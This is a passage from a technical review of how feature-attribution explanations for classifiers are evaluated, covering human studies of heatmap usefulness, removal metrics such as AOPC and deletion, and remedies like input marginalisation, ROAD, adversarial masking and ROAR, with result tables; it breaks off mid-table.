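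This seems to conflict with the ratings that Kazmierczak and colleagues collected, where people slightly preferred *less* sparse heatmaps. But the two findings may be compatible, because a gradient heatmap of isolated specks can be sparse, with a few pixels holding most of the weight, and still compress badly. People in both studies may have done better with, or preferred, broad and smooth patches, though neither paper tests this directly.

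Simplicity alone can't make an explanation useful, since the simplest heatmap is blank and explains nothing. Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between being faithful to the model and being easy to understand. A list of all a classifier's parameters would be entirely faithful, but nobody could use it. A simple story that misdescribes the model would be easy to follow but would lead people to the wrong predictions.

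Their preferred explanation for the fox result is that a heatmap shows which part of an image affected the classifier's decision, but not which feature of that part mattered. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know whether the network responds to their width, their colour or how pointed they are. To test this idea, they used a standard model of human visual judgement to measure how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Heatmaps were less useful when these regions looked more alike, and for the foxes the regions were highly similar with every method.

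The correlation is strong, but much of it may come from the contrast between the fox task and the other two. The tasks differ in many ways, so anything distinctive about the fox task could produce a similar pattern. The idea is still convincing, and it applies to text too. For example, highlighting "not" in a review shows that the word mattered but doesn't show which phrase it reversed.

### Setting the faithfulness of an explanation

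Comparing ready-made explanation methods cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods also differ in smoothness, sparseness and appearance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solved this by controlling faithfulness directly. Its 200 participants looked at line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each graph combined random fluctuations with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that took up 15% of its length. A heatmap marked which part of the graph the AI had used, but not whether it had detected a peak or a valley there.

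In the fully correct condition, the heatmap covered the right section. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the right section by 85%, 70% or 55%. All the heatmaps looked similar. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 new ones with the heatmap visible but no feedback. Someone guessing at random would get 50% right on average.

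| Overlap with the true section | Participants | Mean accuracy | Participants who could name the AI's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Here a more faithful explanation did help. Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, a statistically clear difference. Reducing the overlap further made little difference, presumably because accuracy was already close to chance. At 70% and 55%, no participant got more than 75% of the answers right.

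The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The best estimate is a drop of 6.6 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a drop of almost 15 points to a slight gain. Baer and colleagues note that differences of this size between real explanation methods are plausible. Nobody knows how a gap of, say, 0.02 in AOPC would translate into overlap, so the experiment can't show whether the small score advantages reported for new attribution methods matter to people.

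Many participants did poorly even with perfect explanations. In the 100% group, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Across all the groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the shape of the graph, when asked what pattern the AI used.

Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. At 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, although both groups' predictions were barely better than guesses. Self-ratings were somewhat related to accuracy in the 100% group and almost unrelated to it in the others. This is another reason not to treat approval as a sign of usefulness.

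This experiment gives the best evidence that faithfulness can affect usefulness, but its setting made such an effect more likely. The graphs were abstract, so participants couldn't fall back on common sense as they can with a film review. The experiment measured faithfulness as overlap with a known region, which is closer to the tests with planted words than to AOPC. Baer and colleagues chose this measure because removal scores have no known correct answer and depend on settings that are hard to control. Every group saw a heatmap, so the results don't show whether a badly placed heatmap is worse than none.

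### Doing a job with an explanation's help

In the experiments so far, people tried to predict a model's output. In practice, people more often use a model's advice to make their own decisions. Giang Nguyen, Kim and Anh Nguyen (2021) studied teams of people and AI systems classifying images. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, automatic scores for the heatmaps had no relationship with the teams' performance. Participants often succeeded even when the heatmap was badly placed, which suggests that they recognised the object themselves.

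That is a problem of task difficulty. If people can do the task without an explanation, a better one can improve their results only a little. With the foxes, the problem was the opposite, because the explanations may have lacked information that people needed. In either case, usefulness hardly varies, so no metric can predict it.

Baer and colleagues describe three experiments that did find an effect, using explanations that were plainly wrong. Morrison and colleagues gave correct or misleading explanations to people identifying birds, and the misleading ones lowered accuracy, especially among non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found similar harm when people classified architectural styles, and the harm persisted when participants later worked alone. Cabitza and colleagues reported a similar pattern with logic puzzles.

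These results are sometimes relevant to faithfulness but don't measure it. In the bird study, for instance, "incorrect" meant inconsistent with the picture, which is different from being untrue of the model. The simulated AI in the line-graph experiment was always right, so that experiment couldn't separate these two kinds of error either. Baer and colleagues propose varying the AI's correctness and the explanation's correctness independently. That would come closer to testing whether explanations help people notice when a model is reasoning badly, which is the main reason for wanting faithful ones.

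The results also depend on what heatmaps are compared with. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with heatmaps, notes that most of these experiments compare heatmaps with no explanation. When researchers compared heatmaps with other kinds of explanation, the heatmaps usually did worse. The review also describes a medical experiment by Jungmann and colleagues in which heatmaps alone did not improve diagnoses, but heatmaps together with the AI's predictions and confidence scores did. A metric that scores only the heatmap cannot predict such a difference.

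### Few methods and narrow ranges

When a study compares six methods, a correlation across those methods has only six data points, however many people take part. With six points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. So the weak result for deletion in each of Colin and colleagues' tasks is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. According to Baer and colleagues, a 2025 experiment by Kares and colleagues compared only three heatmap methods. Self-reports, objective tests with people and automatic metrics gave conflicting results about which was best, but with so few methods, much of that conflict could be due to chance.

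How well a metric agrees with people also depends on how much the methods' scores differ. In HEDGE's test, KernelSHAP was far behind on both AOPC and human guesses, and HEDGE was ahead on both. Without those two, the rank correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.70, which can't be distinguished from chance with only five methods left. A metric may well identify a very bad method and still be useless for choosing between two good ones. In the leaf study, five of the six methods had usefulness scores between 1.10 and 1.13, with about 30 people in each group, so most of the ranking could be noise, which no metric, including deletion, should be expected to predict.

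Removal metrics also don't measure how an explanation is presented, which can affect whether it is useful to people. AOPC depends only on the ranking, but a person sees colours whose strength also depends on the numbers behind the ranking and on the software's settings. Two heatmaps with the same ranking have the same AOPC, even though one with a single bright spot might help someone and one that is almost uniformly pink might be useless.

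### Was the metric ever meant to predict usefulness?

Defenders of removal metrics can reply that AOPC and deletion are supposed to measure faithfulness, not the goal these studies test them against. If raters prefer an unfaithful heatmap, its poor score on these metrics may be accurate.

The reply is a good answer to studies that use ratings. The near-zero correlations that Kazmierczak and colleagues found are not evidence that the metric fails to measure faithfulness, and a high correlation would have been slightly suspicious.

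This objection is weaker for the husky and wolf task. People had to discover that the classifier used the background, so a heatmap that misrepresented the classifier should have misled them. Faithfulness should matter more in that task than in most, yet the deletion scores still didn't predict which methods were useful. Faithful heatmaps may have been too intricate to learn from, as the result for complexity suggests, or deletion may not have measured faithfulness well. The classifier was a convolutional network, the type for which Jain and colleagues found removal tests unreliable. The experiment can't show whether the scores failed to measure faithfulness or faithfulness failed to make the heatmaps useful.

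The line-graph experiment tests only the second inference, which held for large differences in faithfulness and for at least some participants. This makes it harder to rule out the first inference as the weak point. Defenders reply that AOPC was never meant to predict usefulness. If so, researchers can't cite a high AOPC as a reason to expect that an explanation will help anyone. Papers that report removal scores and then describe their explanations as helpful to users still need an experiment with people.

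## Remedies that change how words are removed or how the curve is scored

A better removal metric could make a good score stronger evidence that an explanation is faithful, but it would still not show that the explanation helps anyone. The simplest repairs change what replaces the removed words, or how the drops in confidence are turned into a score, without changing the classifier.

### Averaging over likely words

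Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, start from the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier gives it a 97.9% probability of being positive. If padding replaces the second comma, the probability falls to 89.0%. A comma is hardly evidence of a good film, so the padding itself probably caused the drop. Their remedy, input marginalisation, fills the gap with likely words instead:

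1. Mask the word, and let BERT estimate how probable each word in its vocabulary is in that position.
2. Put each candidate into the sentence and run the classifier.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities.

In symbols, the classifier's output "without" word $i$ is

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} P_{\text{BERT}}(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{-i}, w)$$

The word's attribution is the log-odds of the original prediction minus the log-odds of this average. These are real log-odds, unlike HEDGE's. Replacing the comma with "not" would lower the probability to 45.7%, but BERT assigns "not" a 0.2% probability of appearing there, so it barely affects the average. Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a BERT probability below 0.001%. This reduces the average number of classifier runs per word from 30,522 to 791 and produces almost identical scores.

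Neutral words in film reviews got an average attribution of 0.053 under this method and 0.175 under padding. But the scores also depend on the language model that supplies the substitutes. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the attribution of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier had not changed. They expect better language models to give better explanations. That may be true, but the explanations then partly describe which words BERT predicts in film reviews.

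To compare methods, they replaced up to 20% of the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions and measured the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. Input marginalisation scored 0.497, the unknown-word token 0.517 and padding 0.528. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced this result and added leave-one-out with plain deletion, as well as a test that deletes words instead of replacing them.

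| Data and test (lower is better) | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out, padding | Leave-one-out, unknown-word token | Leave-one-out, deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, BERT's suggestions | **0.492** | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews, deletion | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | **0.424** |
| Sentence pairs, BERT's suggestions | **0.282** | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| Sentence pairs, deletion | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | **0.251** |

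Ju and colleagues found that input marginalisation goes from best to worst when the test changes. Pham and colleagues argue that this pattern also affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Their other objection is that the average understates the importance of predictable words. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a 97.9% probability of appearing before "stone", so almost all the weight in the average goes to the original sentence. Suppose a classifier gives its label a probability of 95%, and replacing "stepping" with any other word would lower that to 5%. With BERT's probability rounded to 98%, the average is $0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.932$. The measured drop is less than two percentage points, even though actually changing the word would cause a drop of 90.

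BERT predicted the missing word correctly about 49% of the time in film reviews and 65% in a reading test. A person who looks at the highlighting wants to know whether the classifier used a word, and input marginalisation can't show this when BERT can predict the word. Its low scores for such words do reasonably measure how little a word adds to the rest of the text, as with "stepping" when "stone" already implies it. The scores also depended less on the classifier than those from leave-one-out with deletion. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer, 62% of input marginalisation's attributions for film reviews changed sign, compared with 71% for leave-one-out.

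They also question whether single-word deletions need a remedy. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on the reading test. Replacing it with BERT's suggestions lowered accuracy by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points. Deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. When BERT replaced the words LIME deleted, LIME's explanations improved slightly but consistently in tests that retrain the classifier, but they did not match human highlighting any better.

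Natural replacements seem most valuable when much of the text is missing, but a language model then has the least context for choosing them. Kim and colleagues stopped at 20% for this reason, since BERT was trained to fill occasional gaps. Their remedy is therefore least dependable in the later steps of an AOPC curve, where unfamiliar inputs distort the score most.

### Hiding the shape of the gap

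The position of a gap can reveal information even when its contents are gone. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible explanation marks the object, and blacking out the marked pixels removes it, but the black patch still shows which side it was on. A classifier retrained on such images can learn to use the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the sensible explanation gets a poor score.

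An identity separates the two kinds of information. Let $C$ be the correct class, $M$ the mask that marks which pixels were removed, and $x'$ the altered image. Mutual information, $I$, measures in bits how much we learn about one variable from another.

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information the surviving pixels provide once the mask is known, and the test should measure only this term. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image.

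In the left-or-right task, the answer is one bit of information. With black patches, the sum is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ because the mask is visible in the altered image. If the filling hid the mask completely, the sum would be $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, and the explanation would get the correct score.

Rong and colleagues propose ROAD (Remove and Debias), which fills each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. They found that with ROAD, the rankings of attribution methods depended much less on whether they removed the most or the least relevant pixels first. Retraining the classifier also made little difference to the results, so they dropped it and saved up to 99% of the computation.

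The same leak can occur in text. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper worked because a detector could identify which label's words were missing from a review.

Interpolation can hide the mask without removing the evidence. Neighbouring pixels usually look alike, so interpolation restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly, while the middle of a large patch is harder to recover. An explanation made of scattered specks should therefore do worse under ROAD than one made of compact patches, even if both mark equally important pixels. Wang and Wang's experiment with ordinary masking had the opposite bias, because scattered dots did the most damage. Interpolation has no obvious counterpart for text, because averaging the words on either side of "not" doesn't produce a word.

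### Letting another model rewrite the words

A language model can replace the removed words with new text intended to change the prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) trained three such editors in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. Each editor received a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens masked, together with the text's label, and learned to reproduce the original.

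One test masks the 10% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, then has an editor rewrite the text given the other label. If the rewritten text doesn't change the classifier's prediction, the test masks another 10%, and so on up to half the text. The explanation's score is the average share of tokens masked, and lower is better.

Their classifier was Gemma-2b, a small open language model from 2024, in two versions. One had extra training on the classification task, and the other was the general instruction-following version. They counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the share of altered film-review sentences that crossed this threshold, as a range over six attribution methods:

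| Replacement | Gemma trained on the task | Instruction-following Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editor (Pythia-1.4B) | 0.7–1.4% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Editor (Pythia-2.8B) | 0.4–1.0% | 0.8–2.6% |
| Editor (GPT-J-6B) | 0.4–2.4% | 5.2–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |

For the instruction-following model, nearly every text with mask or unknown-word tokens was out-of-distribution, while most of the editors' texts were not. The range for deletion is wide because the result depends on which words an attribution method ranks highest. Two explanations of the same model can therefore produce very different amounts of out-of-distribution text, which makes comparing them directly less reliable.

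The low figures in the left column are less reassuring than they look. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain them by citing earlier work in which training on one task made models less sensitive to changes in style. If this explanation is right, the low figures mean that the model no longer detects unusual text, and its label for a text full of mask tokens may still be arbitrary. The figures for blocked attention are ambiguous for a different reason. Blocking a model's attention to some words makes the rest harder to predict, even when the situation is familiar.

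With the task-trained Gemma, all the replacement rules gave similar rankings of the attribution methods. With the instruction-following version, only the three editors agreed with one another. This is some evidence for the editors, but all three were trained on the same task with the same kind of examples, so they might share biases.

A successful edit shows that the classifier responds to the new words, not that it relied on the old ones. An editor that changes "a new film" to "a terrible film" will probably flip the label even if "new" contributed nothing. The score therefore depends partly on whether a strong adjective fits in the highlighted positions. Even with randomly chosen words, the editors flipped 34% to 39% of the task-trained model's labels on IMDB reviews. Comparing each method with this random baseline helps, and several did not clearly beat it. On film-review sentences, KernelSHAP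 and integrated gradients did about as well as random words, and for the instruction-following model on news articles, no method consistently did better than random words.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that an editor may exploit the classifier's shortcuts, flipping the label with a word that has little to do with the evidence in the original text.

### Natural or empty, but seldom both

An ideal replacement for removed words would keep none of their evidence, add no new evidence, and leave text that resembles the training data. The remedies so far give up one of these properties to get another. Mask tokens add no evidence, but the model may never have learned to handle them. Words suggested by BERT read well but often restore the removed word. Editor models also produce fluent text, but they are designed to add evidence for another label.

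Pham and colleagues consider leaving the original word out of the average, so that BERT could not put "stepping" back. But if BERT gives "stepping" nearly all the probability, every other word is implausible, and the result is an unfamiliar text again. Even a perfect language model would have this problem with predictable words.

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five ways of rewriting texts to change a BERT classifier's output. Older methods, which use the classifier's internals to choose substitute words, were good at changing the output, while methods based on large language models wrote more natural texts but often failed to change it. McAleese and Keane recommend combining the two. This seems worth trying, but a metric based on the combined method would be uninformative if the method either always or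 never changed the output.

### Replacing features with adversarial values

Another option is to replace features with values that reliably mislead the model instead of natural content. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) does this for images, audio and EEG (recordings of electrical activity in the brain). Its method, Adversarial Information Masking, first makes an attacked copy of the whole input by changing every feature slightly in whatever direction increases the model's error. It then copies the attacked values into the original, but only for the features the explanation ranks highest or lowest. It sets the size of the attack so that replacing every feature reduces accuracy to chance.

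Hsieh and colleagues compared this with setting features to zero and with an extended version of ROAD's interpolation. The most faithful explanation method depended on the rule:

| Input | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio waveforms | Gradient, unsigned | Integrated gradients, unsigned | Integrated gradients, unsigned |
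| Audio spectrograms | SmoothGrad, unsigned | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by electrode | SmoothGrad, squared | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| EEG, by time | SmoothGrad, squared | Input times gradient, unsigned | Integrated gradients |
| EEG, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

In every row, the adversarial rule ranks a different method first than either of the other two rules does. Some of these differences mean little. On images, for example, the top two methods under the adversarial rule scored 0.728 and 0.724, with standard deviations above 0.05.

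To find out which rule to trust, Hsieh and colleagues tested each one on a random attribution. Removing the features it ranks highest should have the same effect as removing those it ranks lowest, so the gap between the two curves should be zero. The gap was at most 0.003 when removed features were replaced with adversarial values, but it reached 0.088 with interpolation (on spectrograms) and 0.126 with zeros (on EEG by time).

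This check is weak because the reverse of a random order is another random order. With enough repetitions, the two curves must coincide under any replacement rule, provided that the program treats both ends of the ranking alike. A gap can therefore mean that there were too few repetitions or that the program treats the two ends differently. Jain and colleagues found that black squares made every ranking look equally good. The check can't detect that problem, because both curves would fall equally fast.

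The image results contain an example. This table gives the average fall in accuracy when the top-ranked features go first, as a share of the fall when everything is replaced:

| Ranking | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.724 | 0.800 | 0.762 |
| SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 0.728 | 0.798 | 0.758 |
| Random | 0.527 | 0.535 | 0.763 |

Zeroing passes the check with a gap of only −0.001, even though a random ranking does as well as Grad-CAM under it. Adversarial values and interpolation both easily separate Grad-CAM from a random ranking. This result is better evidence for adversarial values than the check is, but it supports interpolation just as much.

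The second check was consistency. For each combination of dataset, model and feature type, Hsieh and colleagues ranked the explanation methods twice, once removing the most relevant features first and once removing the least relevant first, and correlated the two rankings. By their count, adversarial values gave the highest correlation in 30 of 48 settings, interpolation in 10 and zeros in 8. Interpolation was more consistent on all three models for ImageNet, the largest image dataset they used. They warn that consistency alone doesn't make a rule unbiased.

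The choice of adversarial values brings back the concern that Crothers and colleagues raised, that such tests measure sensitivity and only appear to measure faithfulness. If the attack changes each feature by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ rises by roughly

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \varepsilon \sum_{i \in S} \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

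where $S$ is the set of replaced features. To a first approximation, then, the best possible ranking is by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign. Unsigned or squared gradients did win in four of the six rows. The test favours them for the same reason that a deletion test favours leave-one-out.

The formula may also explain the largest reversal in the results. On spectrograms, the plain gradient with signs had a gap of 0.657 under interpolation, the best of any method, but only 0.003 under adversarial values, about the same as random. A signed ranking puts large positive gradients at the top and large negative ones at the bottom. An attack can exploit both, so the two curves fall together. Hsieh and colleagues read the result as a sign that unsigned gradients match the model's behaviour better, but unsigned gradients would score better under the attack even if they didn't.

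In Wang and Wang's linear example, the feature with weight 2 contributed more than the one with weight 5 because its value was larger. An adversarial change of 0.05 to each lowers the output by 0.10 and 0.25, respectively, so the feature with weight 5 looks more important. Adversarial Information Masking is a reasonable way to find which features affect the output most when changed slightly, but a person who asks why the model made this prediction usually wants the features ranked by how much they contributed.

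Setting the attack's size separately for each model removes one part of the concern, because a robust model no longer scores badly just for being hard to disturb. Hsieh and colleagues did not test language models. A text version would have to change embeddings, and the altered embeddings would generally not correspond to any word.

### Removing words in proportion to their scores

The remaining repairs use the attribution scores themselves as well as their order. Ordinary comprehensiveness treats every word above the cut-off alike. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* introduced soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which remove part of every word's embedding instead. In the sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of the numbers in its embedding, and the rest, chosen at random, are set to zero. In the comprehensiveness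 test, the same word loses about 80%. The paper reports that the soft versions score more faithful explanations higher more consistently than the ordinary ones do.

An embedding with a fifth of its numbers missing is not the embedding of any word, so the inputs are still unfamiliar. Researchers nevertheless use the soft metrics for large language models. *Noiser* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for such models, adds the two soft scores and uses the sum as its final measure of faithfulness. The two scores test different claims, and a gain on one can hide a loss on the other in the sum.

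There is also a flaw in the arithmetic, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified and tried to correct. They study decoder-only models such as Llama, which write text one token at a time, and measure how far the probabilities for the next token shift. In the version of the soft metrics they examine, each word's whole embedding survives with a probability equal to its score. A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more of the text and does better on sufficiency. These are their results for IMDB reviews with Llama:

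| Attribution method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ELLM (their own) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores come second, simply because they keep the most words.

The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

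$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

All methods then keep the same expected share of the $m$ words. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. With a target of 0.5, the first needs no change ($\alpha = 1$). The second needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which takes the square root of each score and gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The two explanations now tie, as they should if they differ only in scale. But the first method originally scored the top word 9 times as high as the bottom one, and the second scored it 81 times as high. The correction erases that difference too, so the corrected evaluation only partly tests the size of the scores.

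Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve. On sufficiency, random scores fell to last place on average for both Llama and Mistral, another open model. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model, and beat two and tied with a third on the other. On film-review sentences with Llama, the methods beat random scores only when the target was about 0.5 or higher. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or whether the attributions are wrong. Inputs made mostly of zeros might also produce this pattern.

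One model's results on BoolQ suggest that the inputs are part of the problem. The comprehensiveness score divides how far the altered text shifts the model's output by how far an input made entirely of zeros shifts it. Comprehensiveness was 2.40 for Grad-ELLM and 1.89 for random scores, so erasing some of the words at random moved the output almost twice as far as erasing all of them. Lost information alone seems unlikely to explain that result.

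These large values also dominate the average on which Grad-ELLM has the best comprehensiveness for that model. Without BoolQ, it would come fourth of the eight methods. Huang and Chan used these scores to choose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset, which gives it an advantage.

A second version of the test holds the attention weights at their values for the original text, so that a missing word can't redirect the model's attention. Grad-ELLM ranked first on comprehensiveness for both models in the main test. In this version, it ranked first for one model and seventh of nine for the other, counting random scores as one of the nine. Controlling how much text each method keeps removes one unfair advantage, but the ranking still depends on how the program removes the rest.

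### Scoring the size of the attributions

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, keep the usual insertion and deletion tests for images and change only the scoring. Adding the same constant to every pixel's attribution leaves insertion and deletion scores unchanged, because the order stays the same, although it can make unimportant pixels look important. Their magnitude-aligned score penalises this. After $k$ steps of the insertion test, let $\text{MR}_k$ be the model's confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\text{DR}_k$ the share of the total attribution that belongs to the features inserted so far. Then

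$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\text{MR}_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\left|\text{MR}_k - \text{DR}_k\right|$$

An explanation scores best when each feature's share of the attribution matches the share of the model's confidence it produces. For example, a first feature with 70% of the attribution would also produce 70% of the confidence.

This remedy handles a case that Normalized AOPC could not. For the linear model with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, inserting the features in the best order gives outputs of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The running totals of the correct attributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0) match these outputs exactly, and the attributions score 0.90. The misleading attributions (0.28, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.19) rank the features in the same order, but their running totals are 0.28, 0.55, 0.81 and 1.0, and they score 0.66.

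Walker and colleagues tested the score on photographs and satellite images. Adding a constant changed it by 20% to 28% and left the older scores unchanged, as the definitions imply. The score was also more consistent across images. For one network on ImageNet, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.68 for deletion and from 0.48 to 0.63 for insertion. But they deliberately chose three attribution methods whose heatmaps look very different, and a score that favored one visual style would also have a higher alpha.

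The main example from Walker and colleagues makes that a real possibility. Two heatmaps of a warplane score 0.992 and 0.975 on ordinary insertion. The penalty lowers the scores to 0.809 and 0.908, so the second heatmap, which is sharper and less noisy, now scores higher, "as expected". They may be right about the pixels they call noise, but the example doesn't show that the network ignored them. Expecting the cleaner heatmap to score higher is a judgement of plausibility.

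Redundant evidence is also a problem for this score. If "great" and "superb" are each enough for full confidence, inserting either one produces the whole response. An explanation that gives all the credit to "great" matches this perfectly and scores 1. One that divides the credit equally between the two words scores 0.75, although most people would call it the better explanation. The score also uses the absolute size of each attribution, so it would not detect the sign errors that Liu and colleagues looked for. The tests still start from a blurred image or end with a black one, so the model's reaction to unfamiliar inputs affects the new score as it did the old ones.

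## Remedies that retrain or adapt the model

Every repair described so far leaves the classifier unchanged, so its reaction to unfamiliar inputs can still affect the score. Researchers have also tried training models on altered inputs. A fall in accuracy should then reflect the loss of information in the removed features rather than the model's lack of training on texts with gaps.

### Remove and retrain

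The best-known version is ROAR (Remove And Retrain), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, the source of the objection about distribution shift. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with an average colour.
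3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for removal levels from 10% to 90%, with five training runs at each level.

Removing the features that a good explanation ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing features ranked at random. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on three image collections with ResNet-50. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

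The results for random rankings are the best argument for retraining. On ImageNet, the original network was right 76.7% of the time. When random masking removed 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels were still enough to classify most images, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy was due to the unfamiliar input.

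Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the others. In both columns of this table, the new networks see 10% of each image:

| Ranking (ImageNet) | Accuracy with top 90% removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector, ignoring the model | 65.9% | 65.8% |
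| Plain gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

Under ROAR, three popular methods (plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over those copies, did far better. The result reverses when the test keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. Hooker and colleagues set this reverse test aside because it separated the methods less clearly. The disagreement still matters, because a person reading a heatmap looks mainly at its top tenth.

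### Which model does ROAR evaluate?

ROAR evaluates explanations using retrained networks, which differ from the network that produced the explanations. Hsia and colleagues object to ROAR for this reason, and *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on image attribution, draws the same distinction. AOPC measures one model, whereas ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may contain the same information.

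A test on artificial data by Hooker and colleagues shows that the two questions can have very different answers. The data have 16 features, all affected by a shared source of noise, and only four contain any signal about the label. By their standard, the worst possible ranking puts the 12 signal-free features first. Removing those features without retraining quickly lowers accuracy, while ROAR shows no loss until all 12 are gone. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for retraining. But a linear model can use the signal-free features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. If the trained model does this, it depends on the signal-free features, and ROAR hides that dependence.

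### Redundant words

Redundancy in text is a problem for ROAR. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explanation assigns all the importance to "great", masking that word leaves "liked", and a retrained model still gets the label right. The ROAR result therefore doesn't show whether the explanation was wrong or the text was redundant.

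Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of words, retrains the model, computes new attributions with the retrained model, then masks another 10% and repeats. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly, so the next round masks it. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, with a linear model's weights as the explanation, Recursive ROAR matched the correct removal order, while ordinary ROAR did not. On long, repetitive hospital records used to detect diabetes, the plain gradient beat random masking only under Recursive ROAR.

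Madsen and colleagues then tested RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention on eight datasets. Their score is the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for masking guided by the explanation. They express it as a percentage of the area that would result if accuracy fell immediately to its level with every word masked. A score of zero or below means the explanation method did no better than random masking.

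| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
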